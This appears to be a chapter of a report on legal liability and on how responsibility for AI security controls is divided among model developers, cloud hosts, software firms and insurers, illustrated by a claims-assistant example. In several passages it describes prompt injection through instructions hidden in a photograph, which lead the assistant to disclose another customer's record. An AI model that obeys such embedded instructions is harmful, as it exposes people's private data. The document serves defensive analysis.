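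The new directive expressly covers software, including software used through the cloud, and treats an AI system's provider as a manufacturer. A firm that puts its name on a product also counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is liable too if the component made the whole product defective. Components include digital services that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Running the assistant's model seems to fit that description, so a host with almost no role under the AI Act may well be liable under the directive, though no court has yet decided this.

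Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a driver that the car is safe, and the wheel comes off on the motorway. The driver could claim for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property. The claim might fall on several firms:

| Firm | Possible basis for liability | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Put its name on the assistant | The assistant was not defective |
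| Software firm | Developed the assistant | The assistant was not defective |
| Vehicle specialist | Supplied a defective component, or substantially modified the model | The defect was in a part that its training did not affect |
| Model developer | Supplied a defective component | The fault came from the assistant's design or the software firm's instructions |
| Cloud company | Supplied a defective digital service | It ran the model correctly |

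Under the directive, unless product-safety law already supplies a test, a modification is substantial if it changes a product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Unlike the Commission's one-third rule, this test does not depend on the amount of computation. Training on its 50,000 photographs could therefore make the specialist liable as a manufacturer, even though that training falls far below the AI Act's threshold.

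When several firms are liable for the same damage, the driver can recover the full amount from any one of them. The firm that pays can then seek contributions from the others. The driver does not have to work out whether the developer's image encoder or the specialist's training caused the mistake if they can show that the assistant as a whole was defective.

Proving that could still be hard. Once the driver has presented a plausible case, a court can order a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, and can presume a defect if the defendant refuses. But if the driver sues only the insurer and the cloud company holds the crucial logs, the order may produce very little.

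The directive also does not apply to information as such. In a 2021 case about the Austrian newspaper *Krone*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a printed copy was not a defective product merely because its health column gave harmful advice. The insurer might argue that "the car is safe to drive" is also just information, and the driver would reply that the software misread the photograph. The driver's argument looks stronger because the directive was written with AI in mind, but the courts have not settled the question.

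Some victims will have to rely on other laws, because the directive compensates only individuals and does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a wrongly rejected claim. The woman whose record the assistant read out to a stranger would rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation. Under that regulation, any firm partly responsible for unlawful processing can be liable for the whole damage.

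The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI's output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Fault-based claims now depend on each country's own law, and several members of the European Parliament want the EU to try again. Uuk told Jahangir that recent incidents, in which companies' experiments affected outsiders, had exposed gaps in protection for people and businesses. The Product Liability Directive would not help a business harmed in this way, and it generally does not cover products not yet on the market.

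### What courts have decided

Courts have so far had little difficulty holding the firm that faces the public responsible. They have said much less about its suppliers.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but a page it linked to contradicted this. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument.

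In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) sees the case as a potential precedent for a duty of care over chatbots. The ruling has little direct legal force because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not consider whether an outside supplier should share the cost.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer to that question. Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of its chatbots, died by suicide. She also sued Google, where the company's founders had previously worked on similar models. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

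The judge also let the claim against Google as a component manufacturer continue, because Garcia had alleged that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. A model supplier therefore cannot assume that an American court will dismiss such a claim at the outset. But a judge at this stage has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order did not find that the app was defective, that it caused the death or that Google had done what Garcia alleged. It also did not establish that supplying a model or cloud computing would be enough without taking part in the integration. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury will not answer these questions.

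The German ruling of June 2026 concerned the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. According to Schneier, the court held Google liable for them as "an expression of Google's business activities". It rejected the defence that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. A court that reasoned the same way might give little weight to a line in the claims assistant's terms advising customers to consult a mechanic.

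Google developed the model and published the summaries, so the court did not have to divide responsibility between a supplier and a customer. The ruling may also not be final, and Schneier discusses what would happen "if the German ruling holds". He estimates that Google's summaries contain 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes every search produces a summary, so the true figure is probably lower, but even a small fraction of his estimate would expose Google to many potential claims.

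Schneier would treat an AI agent legally as an agent of whoever deploys it, so the deployer would answer for it as an employer answers for its staff. If an insurer's AI agent harms someone, this rule helps that person, who knows the insurer's name but may never have heard of the model developer. The insurer would then have to recover the cost from whichever supplier was at fault, and whether it could would depend largely on its contracts.

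### What a contract can and cannot move

Suppose the injured driver's losses come to €90,000 and the software firm's contract with the insurer caps the firm's liability at €20,000. The driver sues the insurer, which pays the full €90,000. The insurer can then recover at most €20,000 from the software firm and bears the other €70,000, unless another supplier contributes. If the driver had sued the software firm instead, the cap would not have limited the claim, because the driver never agreed to it. The Product Liability Directive also forbids firms from limiting or excluding their liability to an injured person by contract.

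The directive lets firms agree among themselves who bears the cost. It specifically allows the insurer to agree in advance not to recover anything from the software firm if that firm is a small enterprise and its software is a component of the insurer's product. This may help small firms win business from large ones. It also means the insurer should test the software more carefully, since the insurer will pay for the defects.

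Duties to regulators work in much the same way. The insurer can pay the software firm to test a high-risk system and write its technical documentation. If the software firm fails to do this, the regulator can still fine the insurer as the system's provider, and the insurer can only sue the software firm for breach of contract. A promise to reimburse the insurer is worthless if the software firm has gone bankrupt.

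Article 25 makes an exception for rebranding. A firm that puts its name on somebody else's high-risk system becomes the provider "without prejudice to contractual arrangements" that allocate the duties differently (activeMind.legal, *Article 25*), so the firm and the original provider can agree which of them will carry the provider's duties. The article includes no such wording for a firm that substantially modifies the system.

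Contracts matter most for what the law leaves out. For an assistant that is not high-risk, neither the AI Act nor the Product Liability Directive requires the cloud company to announce that it has compressed the model, or the specialist to hand over refusal rates from before and after its training. The insurer can ask for both in writing. A large cloud company may offer only its standard terms. The insurer then has to decide whether to buy the service without that information, knowing that an injured customer can still claim the full amount from the insurer.

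## Industry frameworks that assign each control to one party

An insurer that wants its suppliers' duties in writing needs a list of those duties and who should perform each one. Industry groups, cloud companies and the UK government have published guidance that can serve as a starting point. Much of this guidance adapts the idea of shared responsibility from ordinary cloud computing.

### Shared responsibility in the cloud

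A company with its own data centre must secure everything in it. When it moves to the cloud, the cloud provider takes over some of this work, and Microsoft explains that the division depends on the type of service. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computers and storage and manages the software. With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider also runs the software that the customer builds on. With software as a service (SaaS), the provider runs the finished application. In *Security, Guardrails, and Observability in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS calls its own part "security of the cloud" and the customer's part "security in the cloud".

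Assigning each control to one party works well when each party's part can fail separately. The cloud company is at fault if a burglar steals a disk from its data centre, and the customer is at fault if an employee makes a database public. A generative model is harder to divide because several parties shape every answer. The claims assistant's advice about a wheel depends on the developer's training, the specialist's photographs, the cloud company's numerical precision, the software firm's instructions and the driver's picture. One party can also undo another's work, as when fine-tuning on harmless recordings weakened audio models' refusals.

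### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project of the standards organisation OASIS. On May 26, its governing board approved CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which divides an AI service into five layers:

- business and usage: what the service is for, who may use it and which industry rules apply
- information: the data it uses and how sensitive they are
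- application: the software around the model, including its tools and safety systems
- platform: the computers and software that run or fine-tune the model
- model provider: the training, testing and documentation of the model

The framework also describes eight roles: model provider, model-serving firm, platform provider, supplier of agent software, application developer, data provider, user, and the people who govern the system. The cloud company in the claims assistant has two of these roles because it serves the model and supplies the computers. The vehicle specialist has no separate role, but counts as a model provider if it significantly modifies a model for distribution.

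The central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, which must answer for it. Another party may be "responsible", which in practice means doing the work, and others may give support. For logins and access, for example, the deploying organisation is accountable and the cloud company is responsible. The two terms are easy to confuse, and even CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong*, the post that launched the framework, refers to "exactly one responsible party" for each component.

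The tables that assign duties have at most five columns, so they combine the model-serving firm and the platform provider. The description of the model-serving role includes protecting the integrity of models as they load and run, but the tables have no row for service integrity. A software firm that suspected its host of compressing the model could not use them to find out who is responsible.

Duties depend on the type of service. With finished software, the provider is responsible for the model, platform and application, while the customer sets policies, trains staff and governs its data. On a platform, the provider supplies computing and basic guardrails. The customer also takes on the application's design and safety systems and decides whether to fine-tune. On rented infrastructure, the customer runs the model and must provide every guardrail.

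The claims assistant is two of these at once, because the insurer buys it from the software firm as finished software and the software firm builds it on the cloud company's platform. "The customer" means the insurer in the first contract and the software firm in the second, so a table for the whole service should use the firms' names.

CoSAI's summary of these shifts is confusing because, for infrastructure services, it marks every layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". It defines "customer-owned" as the customer having full accountability, with no default controls from the provider, and "provider-managed" as the provider owning and operating the layer. The detailed tables in the appendix are a safer guide.

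### Who answers for each kind of prompt

Any text that reaches a model can carry an attack, so CoSAI assigns responsibility for each kind of input. In every type of service, the customer is responsible for user input and the model provider for safety prompts built into the model. The customer is also responsible for system instructions on infrastructure and platforms, while the application developer is responsible for them in finished software. The same split applies to retrieved documents, except that responsibility for them is "shared" on platforms.

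The software firm is therefore responsible for the assistant's standing instructions under both contracts, as the platform's customer and as the application's developer. The insurer can also hold the software firm to account for the garage's report, but the framework does not settle which of the software firm and the cloud company is accountable between themselves. It labels that responsibility "shared", which breaks the rule of one accountable party for one of the main routes for prompt injection.

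The entry for user input is also awkward. As the customer for finished software, the insurer would be responsible for a stranger's photograph that contains hidden instructions, but the software firm is the one that can build a filter to check the photograph before it reaches the model.

Accountability also moves as an agent gains freedom. CoSAI uses six levels, from 0, where the system only provides information, to 5, where it makes decisions in several domains and people review them afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, a person starts each action, and the user or deploying organisation is accountable. At levels 2 and 3, the agent carries out approved plans or works under supervision, and the application developer is accountable. At levels 4 and 5, the application developer and the supplier of the agent software have "shared accountability", which again departs from the rule.

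If the insurer let the assistant settle small claims without a handler, its suppliers would become accountable for more of the assistant's behaviour. The insurer would still answer for the limits it set, but the software firm would have good reason to want a veto over that decision.

### The evidence each supplier should provide

Each assignment in the framework needs evidence. CoSAI lists five kinds: governance records such as policies, technical documents such as model cards, operational records such as logs, assessments such as attack tests, and attestations from outside auditors. It also suggests the minimum evidence for each type of supplier.

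| Supplier | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Model provider | Model cards, training data documents, bias evaluations, results of simulated attacks, a list of software components |
| Cloud or platform provider | A SOC 2 Type II report (an auditor's attestation covering a period of time), a summary of penetration tests, commitments on incident response |
| Supplier of agent software | Documents on how agents behave and how people can override them, a SOC 2 Type II report |
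| Seller of finished AI software | Everything above that applies to its product |

The minimum list for a cloud company does not include its filters, the model version or the numerical precision. A longer list for the platform layer includes guardrail settings and a register of models, so the software firm could cite it when asking for them. Neither list includes a fine-tuner's refusal rates before and after training, which would be the most useful thing the vehicle specialist could provide.

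Agents with more autonomy require more evidence. At autonomy levels 2 and 3, organisations should test every quarter whether a person can override the agent. At levels 4 and 5, they should test the off switch every month or after each deployment.

### One control in the AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, which serves as a basis for certification. Version 1.1 has 247 control objectives, four more than the previous version, in 18 domains (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Thirteen of the objectives make up the model security domain.

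The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025) name five roles: model provider, orchestrated service provider, application provider, cloud service provider and AI customer. An orchestrated service provider coordinates several models or AI services, so a routing service such as OpenRouter could be one. For the claims assistant, the software firm is the application provider and the insurer is the AI customer.

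The prompt differentiation control is meant to help a model resist prompt injection by requiring mechanisms that let it clearly distinguish a user's instructions from data and from system instructions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommend building text markers and data tags into the model's input pipeline. The guidelines cover firms that distribute fine-tuned models as well as original developers, so the vehicle specialist has the same task as the firm whose model it changed.

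The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* recommend that firms coordinating several models tag whatever passes from one component to the next. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* recommend tagging the user's input in the interface and passing it on in a standard template.

Cloud service providers are subject to the general steps for all providers: setting a policy, putting people in charge, documenting the techniques, reviewing them at least annually, training staff, and testing and logging the results. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a separate volume for AI customers, *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, but the shared steps for this control do not apply to them unless the guidance specifies otherwise.

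The matrix divides the same control among several firms, whereas CoSAI looks for one accountable party. Sharing the control suits prompt injection better, because a tag from the software firm is useless unless the developer has trained the model to act on it. But most of the guidance consists of general steps, with only a few sentences specific to each role.

Firms also cannot fully deliver what the control sets out. David C warned that models may never separate instructions from data completely. Markers are of limited help with images. When a customer uploads a photograph of a printed notice, a tag can correctly identify the customer as the sender, but the model still has to determine whether the notice is an instruction or part of the scene.

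A related control requires firms to check inputs and block harmful ones. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidance for application providers gives two older web attacks, SQL injection and cross-site scripting, as examples of hostile input. The shared steps refer to a well-known list of security risks for language models, so a careful firm would also learn to test for prompt injection. But a firm that tested only for the attacks named in its own part of the guidance might never test a photograph that contains instructions.

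The control on caches has a similar weakness. Under it, firms should encrypt caches, restrict access to them and avoid keeping sensitive data. Encryption would not have closed the timing leaks that Gu and colleagues found. The software firm would need to ask its host specifically whether each customer has a separate cache.

### Microsoft, Amazon and the UK code

Microsoft divides AI services into platform, application and usage layers. CoSAI noted in May that AWS had published no shared responsibility model specifically for AI. The closest equivalent is AWS's *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which sorts projects into five scopes by how much of the model and data the organisation owns. Using a public chatbot is scope 1 and training a model from scratch is scope 5. The claims assistant would probably be scope 2 for the insurer, scope 3 for the software firm and scope 4 for the specialist.

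The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses broader roles. Developers create or adapt models and systems, system operators put them into use, and data custodians control access to data and protect its integrity. The code also recognises end users and other people whom a system affects. One firm can have several roles.

These schemes assign three common controls differently when a customer builds on a cloud company's platform.

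| Control | CoSAI | Microsoft | AWS | UK code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | Model provider accountable, deploying organisation responsible | Microsoft for the platform's filter, customer for the application's | Customer, with optional tools from AWS | Developers, system operators and data custodians, for inputs they can access |
| Fine-tuning | Model provider accountable, application developer responsible | Customer, although Microsoft also calls tuning a shared responsibility | Customer | Whoever adapts the model, as a developer |
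| Incident response | Deploying organisation for its procedures, platform provider for giving notice | Microsoft for Azure itself, with no clear division for the AI application | AWS for Bedrock itself, customer for its own side | Developers and system operators |

**Content filtering.** Microsoft builds a safety system into Azure's OpenAI service, but its *Artificial Intelligence overview* says customers must still provide safety systems for their own applications. On Bedrock, customers can choose whether to attach one of AWS's guardrails. AWS may also run automated abuse detection, but it exists to enforce AWS's and the model developer's rules, so the software firm should not count on it to protect the insurer's customers. If the firm moved the claims assistant from Azure's OpenAI service to Bedrock, it would have to add a filter that Azure had included.

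CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering, even though the cloud company or the software firm may run the filter. It also makes the application developer accountable for "application safety systems", which could describe the same filter. Two firms could therefore each read the tables in good faith and conclude that the other is accountable for the filter.

The disagreement is greater over prompt injection. AWS's *Prompt injection security* makes the customer responsible for preventing it, on the grounds that it resembles SQL injection, where AWS supplies a secure service and the customer must write safe code. David C rejects that comparison, and the difference affects who should be responsible, because a programmer who ignores the standard protection against SQL injection is at fault, but model developers cannot yet offer an equivalent protection against prompt injection.

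Some of AWS's advice, such as removing special characters, would not stop a politely worded instruction in a photograph. Its advice to restrict the application's access is much better. In its security framework, Google says both model creators and model consumers can check inputs for prompt injection. This fits the evidence better, since OpenAI made its newer model more resistant and the software firm can limit what the assistant looks up.

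**Fine-tuning.** AWS treats fine-tuning as the customer's project, both in its scoping matrix and in *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*. It advises customers to treat a tuned model as equal in sensitivity to the most sensitive data in its training set. It also warns that the only fully effective way to remove data is to train a new version without that data. Retraining could be expensive for the vehicle specialist if a driver asked it to delete a photograph.

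Microsoft tells platform customers that they are responsible for fine-tuning, but elsewhere on the same page describes this responsibility as one it shares with them. An insurer would need the contract to determine who is responsible. If the specialist's fine-tuning on Bedrock weakened the model's refusals, AWS's guidance would assign responsibility to the specialist, while CoSAI's table could assign it to the original developer, which cannot see the prompts or replies on Bedrock.

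**Incident response.** AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* commits AWS to handling incidents in the Bedrock service and leaves customers to handle their own. If a photographed notice made the claims assistant read out another customer's record, the software firm and the insurer would have to respond, because Bedrock would have worked as intended. Microsoft has a similar programme for incidents in Azure. Its AI guidance advises organisations to plan their response but does not clearly divide the work.

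Under the UK code, both developers and system operators should have an incident plan. This avoids leaving everything to one firm, but the code does not specify who takes charge. The insurer is the natural choice because customers complain to it first, though it would still need a contract that gives it quick access to the cloud company's logs.

### Testing the rule of one accountable party

If each control had one accountable party, it would be clear, for example, whether the developer or the vehicle specialist has to test the model on photographs of wheels. This rule works best for controls that one firm can operate alone, such as tying every policy lookup to the logged-in customer.

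Assigning each control to one party works less well for fine-tuning. Making the model provider accountable is reasonable when training happens through the provider's own interface, but not when someone else adapts open weights and uploads the result anonymously.

CoSAI's definition of a model provider includes anyone who significantly modifies a model for distribution, so the anonymous uploader could count as one. But nobody can ask an unknown person for a model card or a repair. The service would also have two model providers, and the table has only one column for that role.

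CoSAI's guidance on infrastructure services offers a better answer by making the customer accountable for choosing, deploying and securing the model. An integrator that uses an unrelated party's adapter should therefore be accountable for that choice and test the result. For the claims assistant, a contract could make the developer responsible for the base model, the specialist for the changes and the software firm for the decision to use them.

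CoSAI's own example of prompt injection seems to contradict the rule as well. An attack gets past a chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties are accountable:

- the model provider, for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses
- the cloud or platform provider, for keeping customers' processes separate so that the damage cannot spread
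- the application developer, for guardrails, input checks and limits on access to data
- the deploying organisation, for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may use and maintaining incident procedures

The reply is that accountability is assigned by component, not by incident, so each component has one accountable party even when several fail at once. CoSAI replaces the question of fault with "which layer's controls failed, and who owns remediation for each?" This is a good way to organise repairs. After the photographed notice exposed a woman's record, the software firm could restrict the lookup while the developer worked on the model, without either waiting for a decision about blame.

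But the reply holds only if people can tell whether a component has failed, and a model's susceptibility to injection is a matter of degree. A few of OpenAI's attacks succeeded even against GPT-6 Astra, and the framework sets no threshold for what is acceptable. A developer could accept accountability for susceptibility and still maintain that its model had performed as documented. The software firm would need a contract that specifies a test and a maximum failure rate.

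Reed and colleagues warned that harm can also come from the way components interact. For example, if the cloud company shrinks photographs and the developer's model struggles with small images, the assistant could miss a crack in a wheel even though both components behave as documented. Somebody has to test the whole chain, using photographs that have passed through the cloud company's system. The software firm is best placed to do this because it is already accountable for the application's design, but the insurer should have that responsibility in writing.

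CoSAI's framework identifies who is accountable and what evidence to collect, but it sets no penalties or remedies and leaves enforcement to law, contracts and company policy. Under its implementation plan, organisations add responsibility tables to supplier contracts in the first month of a 90-day phase and rehearse incidents in the third. That timetable looks optimistic for a small software firm whose cloud company offers only standard terms. A table that makes the developer accountable for a filter would help the insurer recover an injured driver's compensation only if the developer had agreed to it.

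## How audits and certificates set their scope

CoSAI advises buyers to ask a cloud company for a SOC 2 Type II report, but these reports vary widely in what they cover. A report may cover only the company's file storage, for example, and not the machines that run the claims assistant's model. The insurer can check the scope statement, which lists the services, sites, activities and roles that an audit or certificate covers, sometimes in a single sentence.

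### The choices behind a scope statement

A firm first chooses what an outside auditor will examine, which may be the way it manages AI, a service it sells, a model or a finished application. Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024), a guide from a US certification body, explains that firms usually choose the services their customers use, because customers ask for certificates. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* reports that some firms include every AI service from the start, while others begin with a core set and add to it later. A buyer such as an insurer therefore can't tell from a certification logo on a supplier's website whether the service it wants was in scope.

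ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, then requires the firm to state its role. Under the usual definitions, an AI producer designs and develops AI, a provider offers products or services that use it, and a customer uses them. The software firm behind the claims assistant is the developer's customer and the insurer's provider. Schellman would advise it to seek certification as a provider, because the standard's controls on suppliers would then also cover its dealings with the developer.

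A host's role is less obvious. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), by the UK certification body ISOQAR, lists "AI platform provider" as a role, which fits a cloud company well. But it also counts a firm as a developer if the firm receives a model and decides what computation to run and on which chips. A cloud company that compresses a model seems to do that. If the company's scope statement names only the platform role, the software firm should ask whether the auditor looked at how the company chooses numerical precision.

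The next choice is which suppliers to include. Auditors can examine a supplier's controls directly, rely on the supplier's own certificate, or leave the supplier out and list what they assume it does.

The firm and its auditor also agree on the date or period the audit covers. This can mislead buyers of AI services, because an audit covering a year checks the firm's procedure for changing models but does not normally test each model. The cloud company could replace the claims assistant's model four times in that year and still receive a clean report if it followed its procedure each time.

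Finally, the scope leaves some work to customers, such as turning on the multi-factor login that a host offers.

### SOC 2 reports and the suppliers behind a service

SOC 2 is an attestation report designed by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A firm describes its system and states that its controls meet set criteria, and an independent auditor gives an opinion on both. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

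Every SOC 2 report covers security, while availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, comes closest to service integrity, so the software firm should check whether its host's report includes it. Even then, the auditor tests the controls the host has described. If the host has no control restricting who may compress a model, the report may not mention compression.

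Suppose the software firm commissions a SOC 2 report on the claims assistant, and the firm relies on the cloud company to keep unauthorized people away from the machines that run the model. Under the inclusive method, the report describes the cloud company's relevant controls and the auditor tests them. Under the carve-out method, the auditor leaves those controls out, and the report lists what the software firm assumes the cloud company does.

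| | Cloud company included | Cloud company carved out |
|---|---|---|
| What the report contains about the cloud company | A description of its controls and its own written statement about them | The service it provides and the controls assumed of it |
| Who tests its controls | The software firm's auditor | Nobody, for this report |
| If its former employees keep their access | The auditor should report the failure | The report can still be clean |
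| What the insurer needs to read | One report | This report and the cloud company's own |

The inclusive method is more convenient for the insurer, but it requires the cloud company's cooperation. A large cloud company has little reason to let in the auditors of thousands of customers when it can commission one report and send it to all of them. Most software firms therefore carve out their hosts. The inclusive method is more practical when the software firm and its host belong to the same group or the host is small.

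Auditors call the controls that a supplier is assumed to operate "complementary subservice organisation controls". For the claims assistant, one might be that the cloud company withdraws departing employees' access within a day. The insurer would have to find a matching control in the cloud company's report, then check that the cloud company's auditor tested it, that it worked and that the report covers the right service and dates. If there is no match, neither auditor has examined the control.

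The list of assumptions may be too short, because it depends on what the software firm has promised its customers. If the firm has promised nothing about the model's precision or version, it has no particular reason to list assumptions about either. An insurer that wants them in the report should first get the precision and version into the contract.

Under a carve-out, the software firm still has to supervise its host, the cloud company. Its own controls should include some monitoring, such as reading the cloud company's report every year and following up any failures. Its auditor can test whether the firm did this.

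"Complementary user entity controls" are controls that a report assumes the customer operates. The cloud company's report might assume that the software firm cancels the access keys of employees who leave. The software firm's report might assume that the insurer does the same for claims handlers who leave. If the software firm forgets to cancel a key and a former employee uses it to read customers' photographs, the cloud company's clean report is still correct.

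An audit can also exclude part of a service. An AWS system description lists both Amazon Bedrock and Amazon Augmented AI as in scope. Augmented AI sends a model's uncertain results to people for review, but the description excludes that service's public and vendor workforces. A customer who saw only the service's name on the list could wrongly assume that the audit covered the people looking at the customer's images.

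### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which it directs its work on AI. The organisation sets the system's boundaries, assesses its risks and chooses controls. It lists the controls it uses in a statement of applicability, with reasons for leaving others out. Two certified organisations can therefore have different controls.

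A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the certification bodies. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of them in its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which it uses to assess certifiers. Each auditor needs at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. Every certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on and state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The software firm could truthfully advertise a certified AI management system, but it could not label the claims assistant "certified safe".

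ISOQAR recommends that a scope statement give the firm's role, its activities, the boundaries of its AI use and the statement of applicability. One of its sample statements covers a firm only as a user of AI, for a tool its sales and marketing managers use to check and report sales data. A firm with that scope could truthfully say it was certified to ISO/IEC 42001 even if the audit did not cover the AI it sold to customers.

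Certificates run for three years with annual surveillance audits, as Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* explains. AWS obtained its certificate in November 2024 for four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. A specialist that fine-tuned its model on an AWS service outside those four could not assume the certificate applied.

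AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that customers are "not automatically certified by association", although AWS's certificate may make their own certification easier. To be certified, they must still define their own scope, put controls in place and show an auditor that they meet the standard.

A perfect audit result can also seem to show more than it does. In 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot was recertified with no failures to meet the standard and no suggested improvements. The audit covered areas including governance, risk assessment, data management, human oversight and supplier management, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. The result is good evidence that Microsoft runs an orderly programme, but it doesn't include an error rate for Copilot's answers.

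### Schemes that add AI controls

STAR for AI, a Cloud Security Alliance programme, uses the AI Controls Matrix as its list of controls. At Level 1, a firm answers a questionnaire about its own service. It can pay for automated validation of the answers, which earns a "Valid-AI-ted" badge, but the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* states that this involves no third-party audit. Level 2 requires outside assessment and can build on ISO/IEC 27001 (the security management standard), ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2.

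A Level 2 listing from the first months after the level opened in November 2025 may rest on weaker evidence than a recent one. At first, a firm needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score. It could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them and set a date for fixing them, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025). An outside auditor had examined the firm's management system, but apparently not its answers about AI security. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) has since given certification bodies a method for scoring how well a firm manages the matrix's controls.

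Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes C5, its general catalogue of criteria for auditors' reports on cloud services. An auditor can examine a service on one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2). Rödl (2025), a professional services firm, considers this a deeper examination than certification of a management system. Since July 2025, German health insurers and care providers that keep patient data in the cloud have needed a Type 2 report.

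The BSI published a new edition, C5:2026, in April. It has 168 criteria in 17 domains and applies to audits that start on or after June 1, 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). Until then, a new report may still use the 2020 edition. The new criteria on separating clients could prompt an auditor to ask about shared caches, and those on confidential computing concern protected hardware that can show which model a chip loaded. But C5 covers cloud services in general, so an auditor might not ask about either. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* notes that the process is expensive and mainly feasible for established companies, which would rule out many small software firms.

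BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021) adds AI criteria to C5, covering robustness, performance, data quality, explainability and bias. Customers need both reports because AIC4 does not repeat C5's ordinary security criteria. AIC4 is a poor fit for a generative service. BSI designed it for "standard machine learning methods" nearly two years before ChatGPT, with applications such as classifying images and processing text or speech in mind. It does not explicitly focus on reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily to train language models.

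An auditor could still apply parts of AIC4 to the claims assistant's model, such as the criteria on controlling access to training data. But the BSI has decided not to update the catalogue while international standards are changing so fast. No certification procedure exists for AIC4, and the BSI neither chooses the auditors nor reviews their reports. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* warns that having a report does not mean a service is robust or reliable enough for a particular use. Customers have to judge that and bear any remaining risk.

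In July, the BSI released a draft of a possible successor, A5, a framework for auditing AI systems. Its first set of criteria does not depend on the technology or application. *A5* (2026), by the German security consultancy usd, reports that the draft is meant for every firm in the AI value chain and uses C5's audit method. Consultation closed on August 31. The BSI also has a separate catalogue for generative AI in public administration.

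HITRUST, a US organisation best known for security certification in healthcare, uses the same usage, application and platform layers as Microsoft. Its AI security certification covers the application and platform layers but not the usage layer, which includes staff training and rules for acceptable use. HITRUST adds the certification to one of its ordinary security assessments, which must cover the underlying computers.

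Only a firm that provides a working AI application or platform can obtain HITRUST's AI certification. HITRUST's *AI Personas*, a page from the scheme's draft manual, excludes firms that only develop models, because HITRUST does not certify software that is "built but not installed". It also excludes customers, so an insurer that only used the claims assistant could not seek certification for it, but the software firm could.

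HITRUST lets firms inherit controls, that is, count a supplier's control towards their own assessment. In its example, a software vendor builds a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o without fine-tuning it. The vendor cannot secure the model's training data, so it would probably inherit the control for securing it from OpenAI. Inheritance avoids assessing the same control for every customer, but it only works if the supplier has been assessed. A developer that only publishes weights cannot be certified, so a firm that downloads them may have nothing to inherit for the training data.

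AIUC-1 certifies the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It leaves general IT security to ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701 (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). An AIUC-1 certificate for the claims assistant would cover matters that an ordinary SOC 2 report might miss, but the insurer would still need the SOC 2 report.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who can use it | How it treats suppliers | Time covered |
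|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over a described service | Firms that provide services to others | Includes them or carves them out | One date or a period |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI management system | Producers, providers and users of AI | Examines how the firm manages them | Three years, with annual audits |
| STAR for AI | Controls over an AI service | Firms that build, deploy or embed AI | Asks the firm to document shared responsibilities | Depends on the level and route |
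| C5 with AIC4 | A cloud service that uses machine learning | Cloud providers | Includes them or carves them out | One date or a period |
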